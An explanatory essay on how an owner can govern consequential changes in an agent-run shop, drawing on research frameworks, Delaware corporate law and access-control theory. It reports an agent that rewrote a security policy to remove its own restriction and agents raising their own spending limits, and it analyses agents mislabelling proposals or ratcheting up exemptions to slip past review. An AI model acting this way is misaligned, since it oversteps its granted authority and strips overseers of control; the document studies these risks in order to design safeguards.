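A published limit of $1,500 helps the wholesaler only until somebody changes it. The managing agent might want to raise the limit or let small orders skip the reviewing agent, and either change would affect many later purchases. The owner will probably stop reading proposed changes to the shop if she has to approve all of them, but if none need her approval, the shop may end up running on rules she has never seen.

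She therefore has to identify each **consequential organisational change**. A change is consequential if it is hard to reverse or shapes later decisions, and it alters who decides, what they may do, what the organisation aims at or how others check it.

### Eight changes the shop could make to itself

- **Create or retire an agent:** add a buying agent for candles. Retiring an agent can matter more, since without the reviewing agent no order gets a second check.
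- **Move a task:** give greeting cards to a different buying agent from now on.
- **Replace a model:** run all the buying agents on a newer model.
- **Widen a grant:** raise each buying agent's lease from $1,500 to $2,000.
- **Remove a check:** let orders below $500 skip the reviewing agent.
- **Alter a target:** judge the agents by sales instead of profit.
- **Change who approves:** let the managing agent, not the owner, approve orders above $2,000.
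- **Sell the business:** transfer the stock, the name and the shop's lease on its premises to a buyer.

Each of these changes except the sale might take only a line or two in the shop's settings, so the effort a change takes doesn't show how important it is.

### Doing the work, arranging it and judging the arrangement

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three levels of activity in an organisation of people and agents. **Execution** is doing the work, as when the managing agent gives one card order to a buying agent. **Operational adaptation** changes an arrangement, such as the rule for which agent gets which orders. **Procedure revision** changes how the organisation improves its arrangements, for example by changing which orders the owner audits to see whether the new rule works. Wang writes the improvement procedure as U = (g, a, e, s, r), where the letters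 stand for generating proposals, acquiring evidence, evaluating it, selecting a proposal and retaining it. A change to any of the five is a procedure revision.

Since organisations may classify the same setting differently, Wang asks each one to declare a boundary before comparing arrangements. The boundary specifies which settings are arrangements, which belong to the procedure and which stay fixed. It also specifies who may edit them, how the organisation measures success and over what period. In Wang's main example, a software team may change how it assigns code to reviewers and how it audits the results, but not its definition of success. Wang also wrote a program that checks proposed changes against such rules. In one test, the program allowed a release owner to change the assignment rule but rejected the owner's change to the audit rule. It accepted the audit change once a review board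 had the right to make it.

Wang designed the levels to measure whether changes help, and they don't rank changes by risk. Decision rights count as part of the organisation's arrangements, so letting the managing agent approve a $3,000 order is operational adaptation, just like moving greeting cards to another buying agent. The owner can still borrow the idea of a boundary. For her purposes, a **change boundary** is a declared division between what agents may alter, what they may only propose to alter and what stays fixed.

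### Three rings around the organisation's purpose

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, proposes a boundary of this kind with three rings.

| Ring | What it contains | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Mission, values and each agent's right to decline a task | Humans only |
| Standards | Metrics, governance and audit | The system proposes and humans approve |
| Protocols | Coordination settings, batch sizes and thresholds | The system alone, by testing alternatives against each other |

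Dochkina proposes that humans should have more control over matters closer to "why", and the system more freedom over matters closer to "how". Humans keep the core because errors there spread through the whole system. The scheme takes up a few lines of a paper mainly about how agents coordinate, and Dochkina calls it a theoretical model that still needs testing.

The principle is easy to remember, but "how" covers some important matters, such as whether the reviewing agent checks small orders. Those checks affect whether the owner finds out that the shop is failing in its purpose.

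### What company law reserves for shareholders

Companies have long had to decide which acts are too important to leave to managers. In Delaware, four kinds of act generally need a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval.

- **Charter amendments.** The charter is the company's founding document. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires a majority of the outstanding voting shares for most amendments, including a change to the company's stated purpose. A change of name normally needs no vote.
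- **Mergers.** Under the Delaware Code, the merger agreement goes to the shareholders of each company.
- **Sale of all or substantially all assets.** The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires a majority of the outstanding voting shares, except for transfers to a subsidiary that the company wholly owns.
- **Dissolution.** Closing the company needs the same majority. Shareholders can also dissolve it without the board if they all agree in writing.

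If the shop were a Delaware corporation and the owner held all its shares, she alone would cast these votes. But the list doesn't cover every major change. A board can pledge all of a company's assets as security for a loan without a shareholder vote, unless the charter requires one. If the company then fails to repay, the lender may be able to sell the assets without a vote either. A company can also change its business without a vote if its charter gives its purpose as "any lawful act or activity", which the Delaware Code's *Title 8* allows. A gift shop with that charter could start trading cryptocurrency without amending it.

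An owner can fill some gaps by adding to the charter. In one opinion from the Delaware Courts, a company's charter required one class of shareholders to approve the disposal of substantially all its assets or intellectual property.

### Where the schemes disagree

The table applies each scheme to the shop. Where a scheme doesn't mention a change, the entry is the closest fit.

| Change | Wang's level | Dochkina's ring | Delaware shareholder vote |
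|---|---|---|---|
| Add a buying agent | Adaptation | Protocols | No |
| Move greeting cards | Adaptation | Protocols | No |
| Replace the model | A change in capability, outside the levels | Not covered | No |
| Raise leases to $2,000 | Adaptation | Protocols if it is a threshold, standards if it is governance | No |
| Skip checks below $500 | Adaptation and procedure revision | Protocols if it is a threshold, standards if it is audit | No |
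| Judge by sales | Fixed in Wang's example | Standards if it is a metric, core if it is the mission | No, if the charter allows any lawful business |
| Let the managing agent approve large orders | Adaptation | Standards | No |
| Sell the business | Not covered | Core | Yes |

Only the sale needs a shareholder vote. Shareholders can leave the rest to the board partly because they elect the directors, a right that Clagg lists alongside their votes on mergers and major sales. Replacing poor managers is a useful fallback only if shareholders can tell that the managers are doing badly, and an owner who has let agents weaken the checks may not be able to tell.

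The two AI schemes differ most clearly on changes to who approves large orders. Dochkina would require human approval for such a change, while under Wang's levels it is an ordinary adaptation unless the declared boundary restricts who may make it. Dochkina's rings can also be applied to the $500 rule in two ways, one of which lets agents exempt orders from review without asking anyone.

### Four criteria of consequence

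Although the schemes sort changes differently, the reasons behind them overlap. They suggest four criteria.

Reversibility is the most obvious reason to treat a merger or dissolution differently from a new assignment rule. The owner should consider whether she can undo a change's effects as well as the setting itself. Restoring the $500 check takes a minute, but it doesn't let her return a month of bad orders that got through without it.

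A change's **effect on who decides** matters because whoever gains power over one decision can use it in later ones. Counting approvals is a poor way to measure this effect. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) classifies software organisations by who can finally accept the remaining risk of a change. If the owner can overrule the reviewing agent, adding a second reviewing agent adds an approval but leaves the final decision with her. If her accountant can block a payment and nobody can overrule him, removing him changes who decides.

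**Effect on what people can still observe** is easier to miss. In Wang's example, half of all cases are checked, and the error rate is 20% among both checked and unchecked cases. A new arrangement cuts the rate among checked cases to 10%. Among unchecked cases, it might cut the rate to 10% or raise it to 50%. The overall rate would then be either 10% or 30%, but the records would look the same. Suppose the organisation's decision rule, applied to those records, adopts the arrangement with probability q. The rule is wrong with probability 1 − q if the arrangement helps and q if it harms. These probabilities add up to 1, so any rule based on the same records is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two situations.

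People can also miss errors when every check stays in place. Wang simulated a group in which one agent proposed an answer and three others reviewed it. When the chance that a reviewer copied the proposer rose from zero to 80%, unanimous agreement rose from 69.1% to 91.2%, and the group's error rate rose from 3.5% to 9.6%. An owner who let her reviewing agents see the buying agent's verdict first might take the extra agreement as a sign that their decisions were more reliable.

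**Reach** is how much of the organisation a change affects. Wang and Liu describe an order system that labels orders "active" or "cancelled" and needs a new label, "expired", for unpaid orders that have timed out. The code change may look like one extra word and a few conditions, but it can affect refunds, sales analysis and customers' older software. The size of a change alone doesn't determine its reach. Faegre Drinker's *Is a Stockholder Vote Necessary?* (2022) describes a Delaware case in which selling 51% of a company's assets counted as selling "substantially all" of them, because the company was abandoning its historically profitable business. In another case, selling 80% didn't count, because the company existed to hold and sell investments.

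Zhu sorts changes by reversibility and "blast radius", which is similar to reach. Skipping checks on small orders could look minor by those two criteria alone. Zhu's design partly guards against this by permanently separating the agents that do the work from those that review and supervise it. A shop without that separation also needs the other two criteria.

A workable rule is to treat a change as consequential if it gives somebody new power over later decisions or substantially reduces what the owner can observe. Other changes qualify if their effects are both hard to undo and far-reaching.

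| Change | Can she undo it? | Who decides | What she can observe | Reach | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a buying agent | Yes, its lease expires in 48 hours | Same | Same | Candles | No |
| Move greeting cards | Yes | Same | Same | Cards | No |
| Replace the model | The setting, but not orders already placed | Same on paper | Old results no longer predict new ones | Every purchase | Yes |
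| Raise leases to $2,000 | Yes, for new leases | Buying agents gain a little | Same | Every lease, within $10,000 a month | Not by itself |
| Skip checks below $500 | The rule, but not missed errors | Buying agents decide alone | Errors in small orders disappear | All small orders | Yes |
| Judge by sales | The target, but not the stock bought to meet it | Same | Old and new scores don't compare | Every agent | Yes |
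| Let the managing agent approve large orders | Yes, if she keeps the right to withdraw it | Managing agent gains | She may stop seeing them | The largest orders | Yes |
| Sell the business | No | Buyer | Almost nothing | Everything | Yes |

Some of these verdicts depend on how the owner handles the change. An owner who has tested the new model on her routine tasks has less reason to worry about it. A new target is less confusing if she follows Wang's advice to report results under the old and new criteria separately. Otherwise the agents could appear to improve only because the measure changed.

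### Small changes that add up

Suppose the managing agent lets orders up to $100 skip the reviewing agent, and raises the exemption by $100 every week. Each increase looks trivial, but after 15 weeks a buying agent can spend its whole $1,500 in one order without review.

Delaware courts have faced a similar problem with asset sales. Liberty Media disposed of assets in four transactions over seven years, and a trustee for its bondholders argued that together they made up substantially all its assets. Davis Polk's *Delaware Weighs in on the Meaning of “Substantially All”* reports that the Court of Chancery disagreed and set out a test for when to add transactions together. According to Potter Anderson's *Liberty Media Corp. v. The Bank of NY* (2011), the court declined to treat separate business decisions, each with its own context, as one transaction. The case concerned a bond contract, but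 the court saw no reason to read "substantially all" differently in the law on shareholder votes.

Earlier changes can make later ones look normal. Faegre Drinker describes how the newspaper company Hollinger International had halved its assets without a shareholder vote. When it later sold a division worth more than half its assets, the court treated the company's history of buying and selling as evidence that investors should expect such sales.

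That approach makes sense for a board that makes a few large decisions on their merits, since buyers and lenders need to know which deals are valid. It works poorly for the shop, because an agent can make dozens of small changes a month. The owner should compare each proposal with the last version she approved rather than with the current settings. If the exemption can rise by at most $200 without her approval, she has to approve the third $100 increase.

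A running total works for dollar amounts, but it can't measure the combined effect of different kinds of changes, such as a new model, a reassigned task and a shorter log. For these, she needs to compare the whole shop from time to time with the version she last approved.

### One edit in two classes

The $500 exemption saves the reviewing agent time, so it changes a working arrangement. It also changes the procedure, because it removes evidence that the owner uses to judge the buying agents. Wang proposes recording both effects when one edit has both. Such edits are likely to be common, since Wang and Liu note that a single software change may also alter agents' instructions, configuration and operating policies.

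Recording both effects doesn't settle who has to approve the edit. It is safer to apply the stricter class to the whole edit, or to split it. To split it, the shop could exempt small orders but have the reviewing agent check a random one in ten of them. Because the owner would know the sampling rate, she could still estimate the error rate among small orders, though only roughly if there were few of them. Splitting could also reduce the number of requests she has to review. If every mixed edit went to her whole, she might get so many that she reviewed them as badly as the testers who let dangerous commands through.

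### Agents that label their own proposals

In Wang's scheme, each proposal comes with a contract that names the setting the proposal would change. Software can then check whether the proposer has the right to change that setting. The check protects the shop only if the contract names the right setting. If the managing agent describes the $500 exemption as a change to "order routing", the proposal may go through as a routine adjustment. The agent could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, since the exemption does change where orders go. Dochkina's rings have the same weakness if the system decides for itself what counts as a threshold.

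Software outside the model should therefore classify each edit by comparing the shop's settings before and after it. If any setting that controls review has changed, the proposal goes to the owner, however the agent classified it. An agent may ask for a stricter class but not a looser one, and changes to unclassified settings should need approval by default.

This works less well for instructions in ordinary language. Changing "check every order carefully" to "check every order efficiently" alters one word, and software can't determine how much less the reviewing agent will notice as a result. The owner could require her approval for any edit to the reviewing agent's instructions, though she would then have to read some harmless ones. She also has to prevent the agents from editing the list of classes, because an agent that could edit it could classify any change as routine.

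## Taking a change from proposal to adoption or reversal

The owner has to decide whether to make a consequential change and, later, whether to keep it. Suppose the shop has begun placing about 300 small orders a month, which can average no more than $33 each under the $10,000 limit. The reviewing agent checks every order, which costs $6 per order. It catches nine errors a month that would otherwise cost $150 each in unsold stock, return postage and lost sales. The managing agent proposes to stop reviewing orders below $500, because the shop is paying $1,800 a month to avoid $1,350 in losses.

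This would gain the shop $450 a month if the number of errors stayed at nine. But the buying agents might make more mistakes once nobody corrected them. With 15 errors a month the shop would lose $450, and without reviews nobody could tell which was happening. If the reviewing agent still checked a random 10% of small orders, the results would be:

| Errors a month | Saved on reviews | Cost of errors that get through | Result |
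|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $1,620 | $1,215 | Gains $405 |
| 12 | $1,620 | $1,620 | Breaks even |
| 15 | $1,620 | $2,025 | Loses $405 |

The sample costs the shop $45 of its monthly gain if the managing agent is right, but it gives the owner a chance to discover the mistake if the agent is wrong.

### What a proposal should contain

Wang proposes a "change contract" with eight parts, written p = (τ, v, δ, E, C, cₚ, H, Rₚ). For the shop, it might look like this:

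| Part | What it records | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target (τ) | The setting to change and who proposes the change | The rule for which orders get a second review; the managing agent |
| Version (v) | The version of the setting that the proposal assumes | Review rules, version 7 |
| Edit (δ) | The exact change | Check a random 10% of orders below $500, instead of all of them |
| Evidence (E) | What the proposer knew, and where it came from | Three months of review results from the order log |
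| Comparison (C) | The alternative, the cases covered and the measure of success | Full review; all orders below $500; review costs plus losses from errors |
| Cost (cₚ) | What the change and its evaluation will cost | $180 a month for the sample |
| Horizon (H) | How long to measure the effects | Three months |
| Retention and rollback (Rₚ) | When to keep, watch or reverse the change | Full review returns after three months unless the owner keeps the change |

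The version number prevents one change from accidentally undoing another. Suppose the managing agent writes its proposal on Monday, and on Tuesday the owner adds a rule that every order from a new wholesaler needs a review, which moves the review rules to version 8. Software should refuse the proposal because it was written for an earlier version, and applying it as written could remove the owner's new rule.

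The evidence has to cover the same kinds of orders as the change. Three months of results for greeting cards would only weakly support exempting candles. The comparison sets the measure of success before anybody sees the results, so the managing agent can't decide afterwards that the trial succeeded because orders went out faster.

Wang defines the effect of a change as the expected outcome with it, minus the expected outcome without it, minus any costs that the outcomes leave out. In the shop, full review costs $1,800 a month. Reviewing a sample costs $180 and misses $1,215 of errors, a total of $1,395, so the change saves $405. But the owner can't observe both arrangements for the same orders. If she compares full review in November with the sample in December, holiday trade may explain the difference. She could instead keep some randomly chosen buying agents under full review during the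 trial and compare them with the rest.

### Permission to try and reasons to keep

Wang separates the decision to admit a trial from the decision to keep its result. To admit a trial, software or a person checks that the proposer has the right to change the setting, that the version is current, and that the evidence and money are available. These checks don't show that the change will work. The trial's results may show that later, but good results wouldn't excuse an agent that started the trial without permission.

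The owner therefore approves the change to the review rule for a three-month trial, then decides separately whether to keep it. Full review returns unless she decides to keep the change, so it also returns if she is too ill or busy to decide. Wang would also keep records of rejected and failed proposals, because they used resources and can inform later ones. Without these records, the managing agent might propose the same exemption every month until the owner gave in.

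Wang's checking program automates part of the admission decision. It checks the target, version, proposer, evidence, reversibility and cost of admission, but does not carry out the comparison or decide whether to keep the change. In tests, the program accepted a valid change and a valid history of events. It rejected five invalid versions of the change and a history in which somebody relied on information they could not have seen. Because Wang constructed these test cases, they show that the program applies its rules, but not that the rules catch most bad proposals.

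Ordinary records may not be enough to reconstruct a contract afterwards. Wang took three completed changes to Flask, a toolkit for building websites, and recovered 56 events, including reviews and automated tests, from the public record. The record did not show who had held which permissions at the time, what the reviewers had read or how much effort they had spent. The shop should record these things when the managing agent makes its proposal.

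### How much a sample can show

A 10% sample covers only 30 small orders a month. One error in the sample implies ten in total, and two imply 20. The change breaks even at 12 errors, so one extra error in the sample can reverse the owner's conclusion. She would find no errors in about 40% of months if the true number were nine, and in about 21% if it were 15.

She can learn faster by having the reviewing agent check half the small orders during the trial. The table assumes that errors occur independently and that she keeps the change if the sample implies no more than 12 errors a month.

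| Sample during the three-month trial | Orders checked | Monthly gain with 9 errors, or loss with 15 | Chance of dropping the change with 9 errors | Chance of keeping it with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | $405 | 28% | 34% |
| 50% | 450 | $225 | 9% | 20% |

The larger sample is more reliable and limits the loss if the change is bad. If the results are good, the owner can reduce the sample to 10%.

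Checking can also reduce the value an organisation produces. In one of Wang's simulations, an organisation started with the better of two ways of working and conditions never changed. It earned 0.880 units of value per task when it checked nothing and 0.858 when it checked 10% of tasks. When conditions shifted every 40 periods, an organisation did slightly better by checking 40% of tasks when it was uncertain and 2.5% otherwise than by checking a constant 10%.

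Wang also tested a rule that ran checks only when its current estimates implied that they would be worth their cost. When the initial estimate put strong weight on errors being rare and conditions then shifted, the rule earned 0.567 per task, compared with 0.647 for checking a constant 10%, because it ran too few checks to correct the estimate. An owner who is sure that the exemption is safe should still keep checking a small sample.

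### How long evidence should count

The owner also has to decide how much weight to give last year's results. Wang's Study 1 simulated an organisation that chose among three workflows in each of 48 rounds. Each round, it paid for a limited number of checks, chose the workflow that seemed to make the fewest errors and used it for 4,096 tasks. There were two equally common kinds of task. At first, the best workflow had a 16% error rate on both kinds. A specialised workflow had an 8% error rate on one kind but 46% on the other.

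In some runs these rates never changed. In others, the specialised workflow's rates improved to 8% on both kinds of task from round 25, and it became the best choice. Wang varied how much past evidence the organisation kept. The table shows net value per task when the organisation divided its checks evenly between the two kinds of task.

| Evidence kept | Stable conditions | Conditions reversed, all 48 rounds | Conditions reversed, last eight rounds |
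|---|---|---|---|
| Current round only | 0.452 | 0.583 | 0.712 |
| Current round and previous eight | 0.479 | 0.576 | 0.722 |
| Everything | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.483 |

In stable conditions, keeping a full record raised net value from 0.452 to 0.480, because the organisation made fewer bad choices. After the reversal, the old evidence in that record against the specialised workflow outweighed the new evidence for it, and the organisation was still losing value in the last eight rounds. Keeping only the previous eight rounds gave nearly all the benefit of a full record in stable conditions and a much faster recovery after the reversal.

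The numbers come from invented error rates and costs, so the shop shouldn't copy the window of eight. Wang's organisation could run up to 342 checks a round, while a 10% sample would take the shop almost a year to collect that many, so the shop should be slower to discard evidence. It might do better to keep old results until it has a specific reason to think they no longer apply, such as a new wholesaler or a new model.

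In Study 1, Wang also tested whether the organisation gained by regularly reconsidering how it allocated its checks. After a reversal, with eight previous rounds kept, reconsidering initially seemed to add 0.0061 per task. But it also generated extra evidence. When Wang gave the same evidence to an organisation with a fixed method, the advantage fell to 0.0019 and was no longer clearly different from zero. If the managing agent makes better choices after adopting a new way of testing proposals, most of the improvement may come from the extra data.

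### Candidate, eligible, accepted

Wang and Liu's three-stage lifecycle, published in September 2026, separates finishing a change from approving it. They designed it for software, but it also fits the shop's rules. A finished proposal is a **candidate**. It becomes **eligible** if it passes six checks, and **accepted** when everyone with a required and independent say over its remaining risk agrees. Only an accepted change may enter the official version of the system.

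| What prevents a candidate from becoming eligible | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Its aim or meaning is undecided | Nobody has settled whether $500 includes delivery |
| Somebody exceeded their authority or budget | The managing agent has already switched off some reviews to collect figures |
| Its origin is untraceable | Nobody knows where the figure of nine errors came from |
| The evidence is too weak | The figures cover one quiet week |
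| The organisation isn't ready to introduce, monitor or reverse it | The software has no setting that restores full review |
| Nobody has valid authority to accept it | The rules require approval from an accountant who has left |

An eligible change that is waiting for the owner's answer is "acceptance pending", and the shop can remind the owner to reply. This differs from a change with no valid approver, where the shop has to appoint a new accountant before anyone can accept the change. The agent that produced a candidate may help check whether it is eligible, but can't accept it.

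A proposal can also lose its eligibility while it is pending. If the owner cuts the order limit during that time, somebody must check the proposal again under the new limit. Wang and Liu ask for less evidence when a change is local and easy to reverse, and for independent verification when it affects payments or permissions. They present the lifecycle as a framework for testing and have no results yet.

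The shop could combine this lifecycle with Wang's contract by treating the trial and permanent adoption as separate candidates. The owner would accept the trial based on the old review records, and permanent adoption would require evidence from the trial.

### When nobody approves

In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let teams of agents propose and approve their own working rules while building software. The table compares the system's three approval modes with Wang and Liu's lifecycle and with the arrangement common in blockchain organisations.

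| Arrangement | Who approves | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Relic, automatic | Software can approve any eligible proposal | The proposal can go ahead |
| Relic, agent | Member agents | The proposal waits |
| Relic, semi-automatic | Member agents first | Software can supply the missing approvals after a waiting period |
| Wang and Liu | Everyone with a required say over the risk | The change stays pending |
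| Typical blockchain organisation | Members who vote within a fixed period | The proposal fails if too few vote for it |

Relic's main experiment used the semi-automatic mode. A proposal needed at least two supporters, two different approvers, three steps of review and an adoption score of 0.6. Software could intervene after 24 steps, and each run lasted 336 steps.

In one run, changes to the interfaces between parts of a program kept causing failures. At step 12, an agent proposed that the team approve such changes only after comparing them with the written specification and checking current test results. The team adopted the rule at step 21, first enforced it at step 26 and amended it at steps 33 and 59. It affected 12 proposed code changes, 11 of which later went into the main program.

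Du and colleagues compared Relic with similar teams that could not create rules, across ten software projects and three models. Relic's finished software fully met 19.8% of requirements, compared with 14.1% for the other teams. Relic used about 70% more tokens, but in a comparison on two of the models, it still did better when both teams used the same number of tokens. In a separate test with one model, teams that wrote and adopted rules met 15.0% of requirements when they relied on agents to follow the text, and 22.2% when software also enforced the rules.

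Relic was better at adopting rules than at testing each one. In 60 runs, agents proposed 497 rules and adopted 405, of which 393 were still in force at the end. Only 32 of the adopted rules had strong evidence linking their use by other agents to independently evaluated results. The rules helped as a group, but some of the other 373 may have been useless or harmful. If each rule had expired by default after a trial, the teams would have had to look at it again to keep it.

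The semi-automatic mode is reasonable for choosing which buying agent handles cards. It would be a poor way to approve the review exemption, because the owner's silence would eventually count as consent. If the shop used it for routine changes, the log should show when software gave the final approval.

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which keep their money and rules in programs on a blockchain, already run a similar sequence in code. A member submits the exact instructions for a change, and members then vote during a set period. If the proposal passes, many DAOs hold it in a program called a timelock before anyone can carry it out. This **execution delay** gives members time to inspect the change, withdraw their money or ask someone who can cancel it to do so. The delay gives less protection if a group that captures the vote also controls cancellation.

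A delay is most useful when nobody can undo the change. A DAO usually can't recover money it has sent to a stranger, so members need to catch a mistake beforehand. The shop can restore full review in a minute, and it would learn more from a trial than from a waiting period of the same length. An execution delay would suit the sale of the business better.

A basic timelock checks that the instructions match the approved ones and that enough time has passed, but not whether the reasons for the change still hold. If the shop used one, its software should repeat the eligibility checks just before the change took effect, much as it rechecks a queued card order.

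### Why a new model needs new authorisation

Suppose the owner moves the buying agents to a newer model. Their names, tasks and bank access stay the same, so the ordering software will treat them as the same agents. Shajari argues that their authority shouldn't survive on identity alone. In his scheme, a piece of evidence e supports authority at time t only if:

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. As with the trading agent tested only in calm markets, the old order history is still valid but may no longer apply, because a different model will place the next order.

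If the owner carries the old model's record over to a new model, she may overestimate how reliable the new one is. Her running estimate had reached 36 good orders in 40, or 90%, including her starting guess of eight in ten. If the new model gets only 12 of its first 20 orders right, the combined estimate is still 48 in 60, or 80%. If she instead returns to her starting guess when the model changes, the estimate after those 20 orders is 20 in 30, or 67%, which is closer to the new model's 60%. Study 1 had the same problem with outdated evidence, but here the owner knows exactly when conditions changed.

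She could first test the new model on her routine tasks. It could then start with $500 leases and regain the $1,500 limit as its results came in. If the temporary limit reduces the agents' effective authority, orders that the old model had queued will need approval again. The owner reduced the review sample to 10% because of the old model's error rate, so the reviewing agent should also go back to checking at least half the small orders.

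Reopening an agent's authority doesn't always reduce it. Shajari would re-examine only the evidence that the change affects, and would leave the authority the same if the remaining evidence still supported it. Tests showing that the payment tool refuses a $1,600 order still apply after a model change, because the tool doesn't depend on the model.

The principle is harder to apply to smaller changes. Shajari includes changes to an agent's prompts, tools, memory and learned skills, and some agents rewrite their own memory while they work. An owner can't retest an agent every time it saves a note, and nobody can reliably predict which later orders the note will influence. She could require new authorisation when the model, main instructions or tools change, and rely on the regular sample to detect the effects of changes to memory. An agent could still pick up a bad habit between checks, so the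 sampling has to continue even when nobody has deliberately changed anything.

### The cost of waiting

If the managing agent is right about the nine errors, every month the owner spends considering its proposal costs the shop $405. If there would actually be 15, each month of waiting saves the same amount. If she thinks the two are equally likely, refusing the change gains nothing, and adopting it permanently without looking at the results also gains nothing on average.

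A reversible trial does better. She checks half the small orders for three months, then keeps the change with a 10% sample or restores full review. The possible gain and loss during the trial cancel out. Over the remaining nine months, a good change is worth $3,645 and a bad one costs the same. She keeps a good change 91% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so the average gain over the year is:

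½ × 91% × $3,645 − ½ × 20% × $3,645 ≈ $1,300

With a 10% sample during the trial, the average gain would be only about $700, because she would make the wrong decision more often. Almost all of this value comes from her ability to reverse the change, so a trial is worth much less if she forgets to look at the results.

Du and colleagues suggest starting new rules in "shadow mode", in which software records what a rule would have done without applying it. They haven't tested this. In the shop, the reviewing agent would continue to check every order while the software marked those that the exemption would have covered. This would take little extra work and would show how many errors those orders contain now. But it wouldn't show whether the buying agents would make more errors once the reviews stopped, which is what the owner is most unsure about.

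An organisation that tests changes one at a time can also reject good combinations. In an example from Wang, a software team can draft four tasks a day, review five and integrate nine, so it finishes four. Doubling only its drafting capacity raises output to five, and raising only its review capacity to eight adds nothing. With both changes, the team finishes eight. If the shop tried a faster buying agent and a faster reviewing agent separately, it might reject both.

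The other limit on quick trials is the cost of measurement. In Wang's second set of simulations, one organisation continuously paid for evidence about which review arrangement worked best. Where agents often copied each other, its error rate was 1.8%, compared with 3.5% for a fixed arrangement in which agents reviewed work without seeing each other's answers. But its net value was lower, at 0.861 compared with 0.871, because the evidence cost more than it saved. The shop should therefore shrink the sample after a successful trial, and closely measure only changes that could gain or lose more than the checks cost.

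## Who may change the rules of authority

A three-month trial of fewer reviews protects the owner only if the managing agent can't switch the reviews off without asking. Every other limit in the shop also depends on who can change it. If a buying agent can edit its own $1,500 limit, the limit doesn't restrict its spending. An **amendment rule** specifies who may change the other rules, and how.

### An agent that edited its own restriction

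At the RSA security conference in March 2026, George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described an agent that had changed the policy restraining it. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the agent worked for the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company. It lacked the permissions it needed to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. No attacker had compromised the agent, and it passed every identity check. The company found the change by accident.

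The agent had no permission to make the repair, but it had an access right that let it edit the policy withholding that permission. The identity checks established only who was editing the policy, and nobody had been mistaken about that.

CrowdStrike's technology chief, Elia Zaitsev, thinks an agent should never have more privileges than the person it acts for, according to VentureBeat. That rule is sensible, but it might not have helped here, because a chief executive may well be allowed to change security policy. Under least privilege, the agent would also have had no right to change its own limits.

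The story is weak evidence because it is second-hand, names no firm and comes from a vendor. CrowdStrike (2026) had announced new products for securing agents the day before the speech. The accounts also differ. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a company gave an agent its security policy and the agent promptly rewrote it to get around the guardrails, but doesn't mention a chief executive or a repair. The problem has also been reported elsewhere. In November, Jungco's *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (2026) reported that researchers had found agents able to raise their own limits on cryptocurrency spending.

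VentureBeat advises companies to list every agent that can edit security policies or access settings, and to flag any that can change the controls on its own behaviour. For the shop, the list should include any agent that can change the payment tool's limits, the software that issues leases or the reviewing agent's instructions. This would catch an agent that can edit its limit directly, but could miss one that can get the same result through a series of individually permitted grants.

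### Why no general test exists

Ideally, software would check whether the shop's rules for granting rights allow any series of grants that could give an agent a right it shouldn't have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no procedure can do this for every set of rules.

"Protection in Operating Systems" starts with the access matrix and adds rules for changing it. Each rule has conditions, which are rights that must already be in certain cells, and a list of changes. A change can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a user, program or resource. A right **leaks** when a rule puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before. The system is safe for that right if no sequence of rules, however long, can leak it.

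The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Computer scientists already knew that no procedure can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that a set of granting rules can imitate any Turing machine. With agents in place of their "subjects", it works like this:

1. A row of agents represents the tape, and each agent owns the next one.
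2. The rights that an agent holds over itself record the symbol in its part of the tape. One further right marks the machine's position and current state.
3. Granting rules change these rights in the same way that the machine would change its tape. If the machine needs more tape, a rule creates another agent.
4. A particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

No procedure can always tell whether the right would leak, because such a procedure could also tell whether any Turing machine would reach its final state, which is impossible.

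Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affected its conclusion that safety is undecidable in general. They also proved this for other definitions of safety, including one that counts a right only if it appears where it was absent at the start. The problem remains undecidable even when removing rights is banned, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

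The owner may still be able to prove that her own shop is safe. Harrison and colleagues stress that people can settle individual cases and find procedures for restricted kinds of system. But she should be sceptical of a product that claims to certify whatever granting rules it is given.

The test must also exclude trusted people. The owner can give approval rights to anyone, so a test that included her would always report a leak. Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting such "reliable" parties from the matrix before asking what everyone else could do without them.

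### Systems that software can check

Software can always get an answer if the rules are restricted enough, although some restrictions would be awkward for the shop.

| Restriction | Can software check for leaks? | Drawback for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule makes only one change | Yes | No single rule can create a buying agent and give it a right |
| Nobody can create agents or resources | Yes, but it may take impractically long | No new buying agents |
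| Take-grant rules only | Yes, quickly | No way to limit which rights an agent passes on |
| Administrative roles, with a fixed set of agents and roles | Yes, but some rules make it slow | Each new agent needs a new check |

Harrison and colleagues proved the results in the first two rows. They consider the first kind of system unrealistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. In the second kind, the matrix can't grow, so the number of possible states is finite, though it can be enormous.

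The **take-grant model** represents agents and resources as points joined by arrows labelled with rights. An agent with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds. An agent with a "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Agents can also create new points and give up rights. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 that software could check in time proportional to its size. This remains true of take-grant however many new agents appear. But the model is too crude for leases, because it has no way to stop a managing agent with a grant right over a buying agent from passing on every right it holds.

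**Administrative role models** add rules about who may assign roles, such as "the managing agent may make any agent a buyer". With five agents and four roles, there are 20 possible assignments and 2²⁰, or about a million, possible arrangements. A computer can check them all, but checking is much faster if the only condition for receiving a role is already having certain other roles. Software can then keep adding the roles the rules allow until no more can be added, which takes at most 20 additions.

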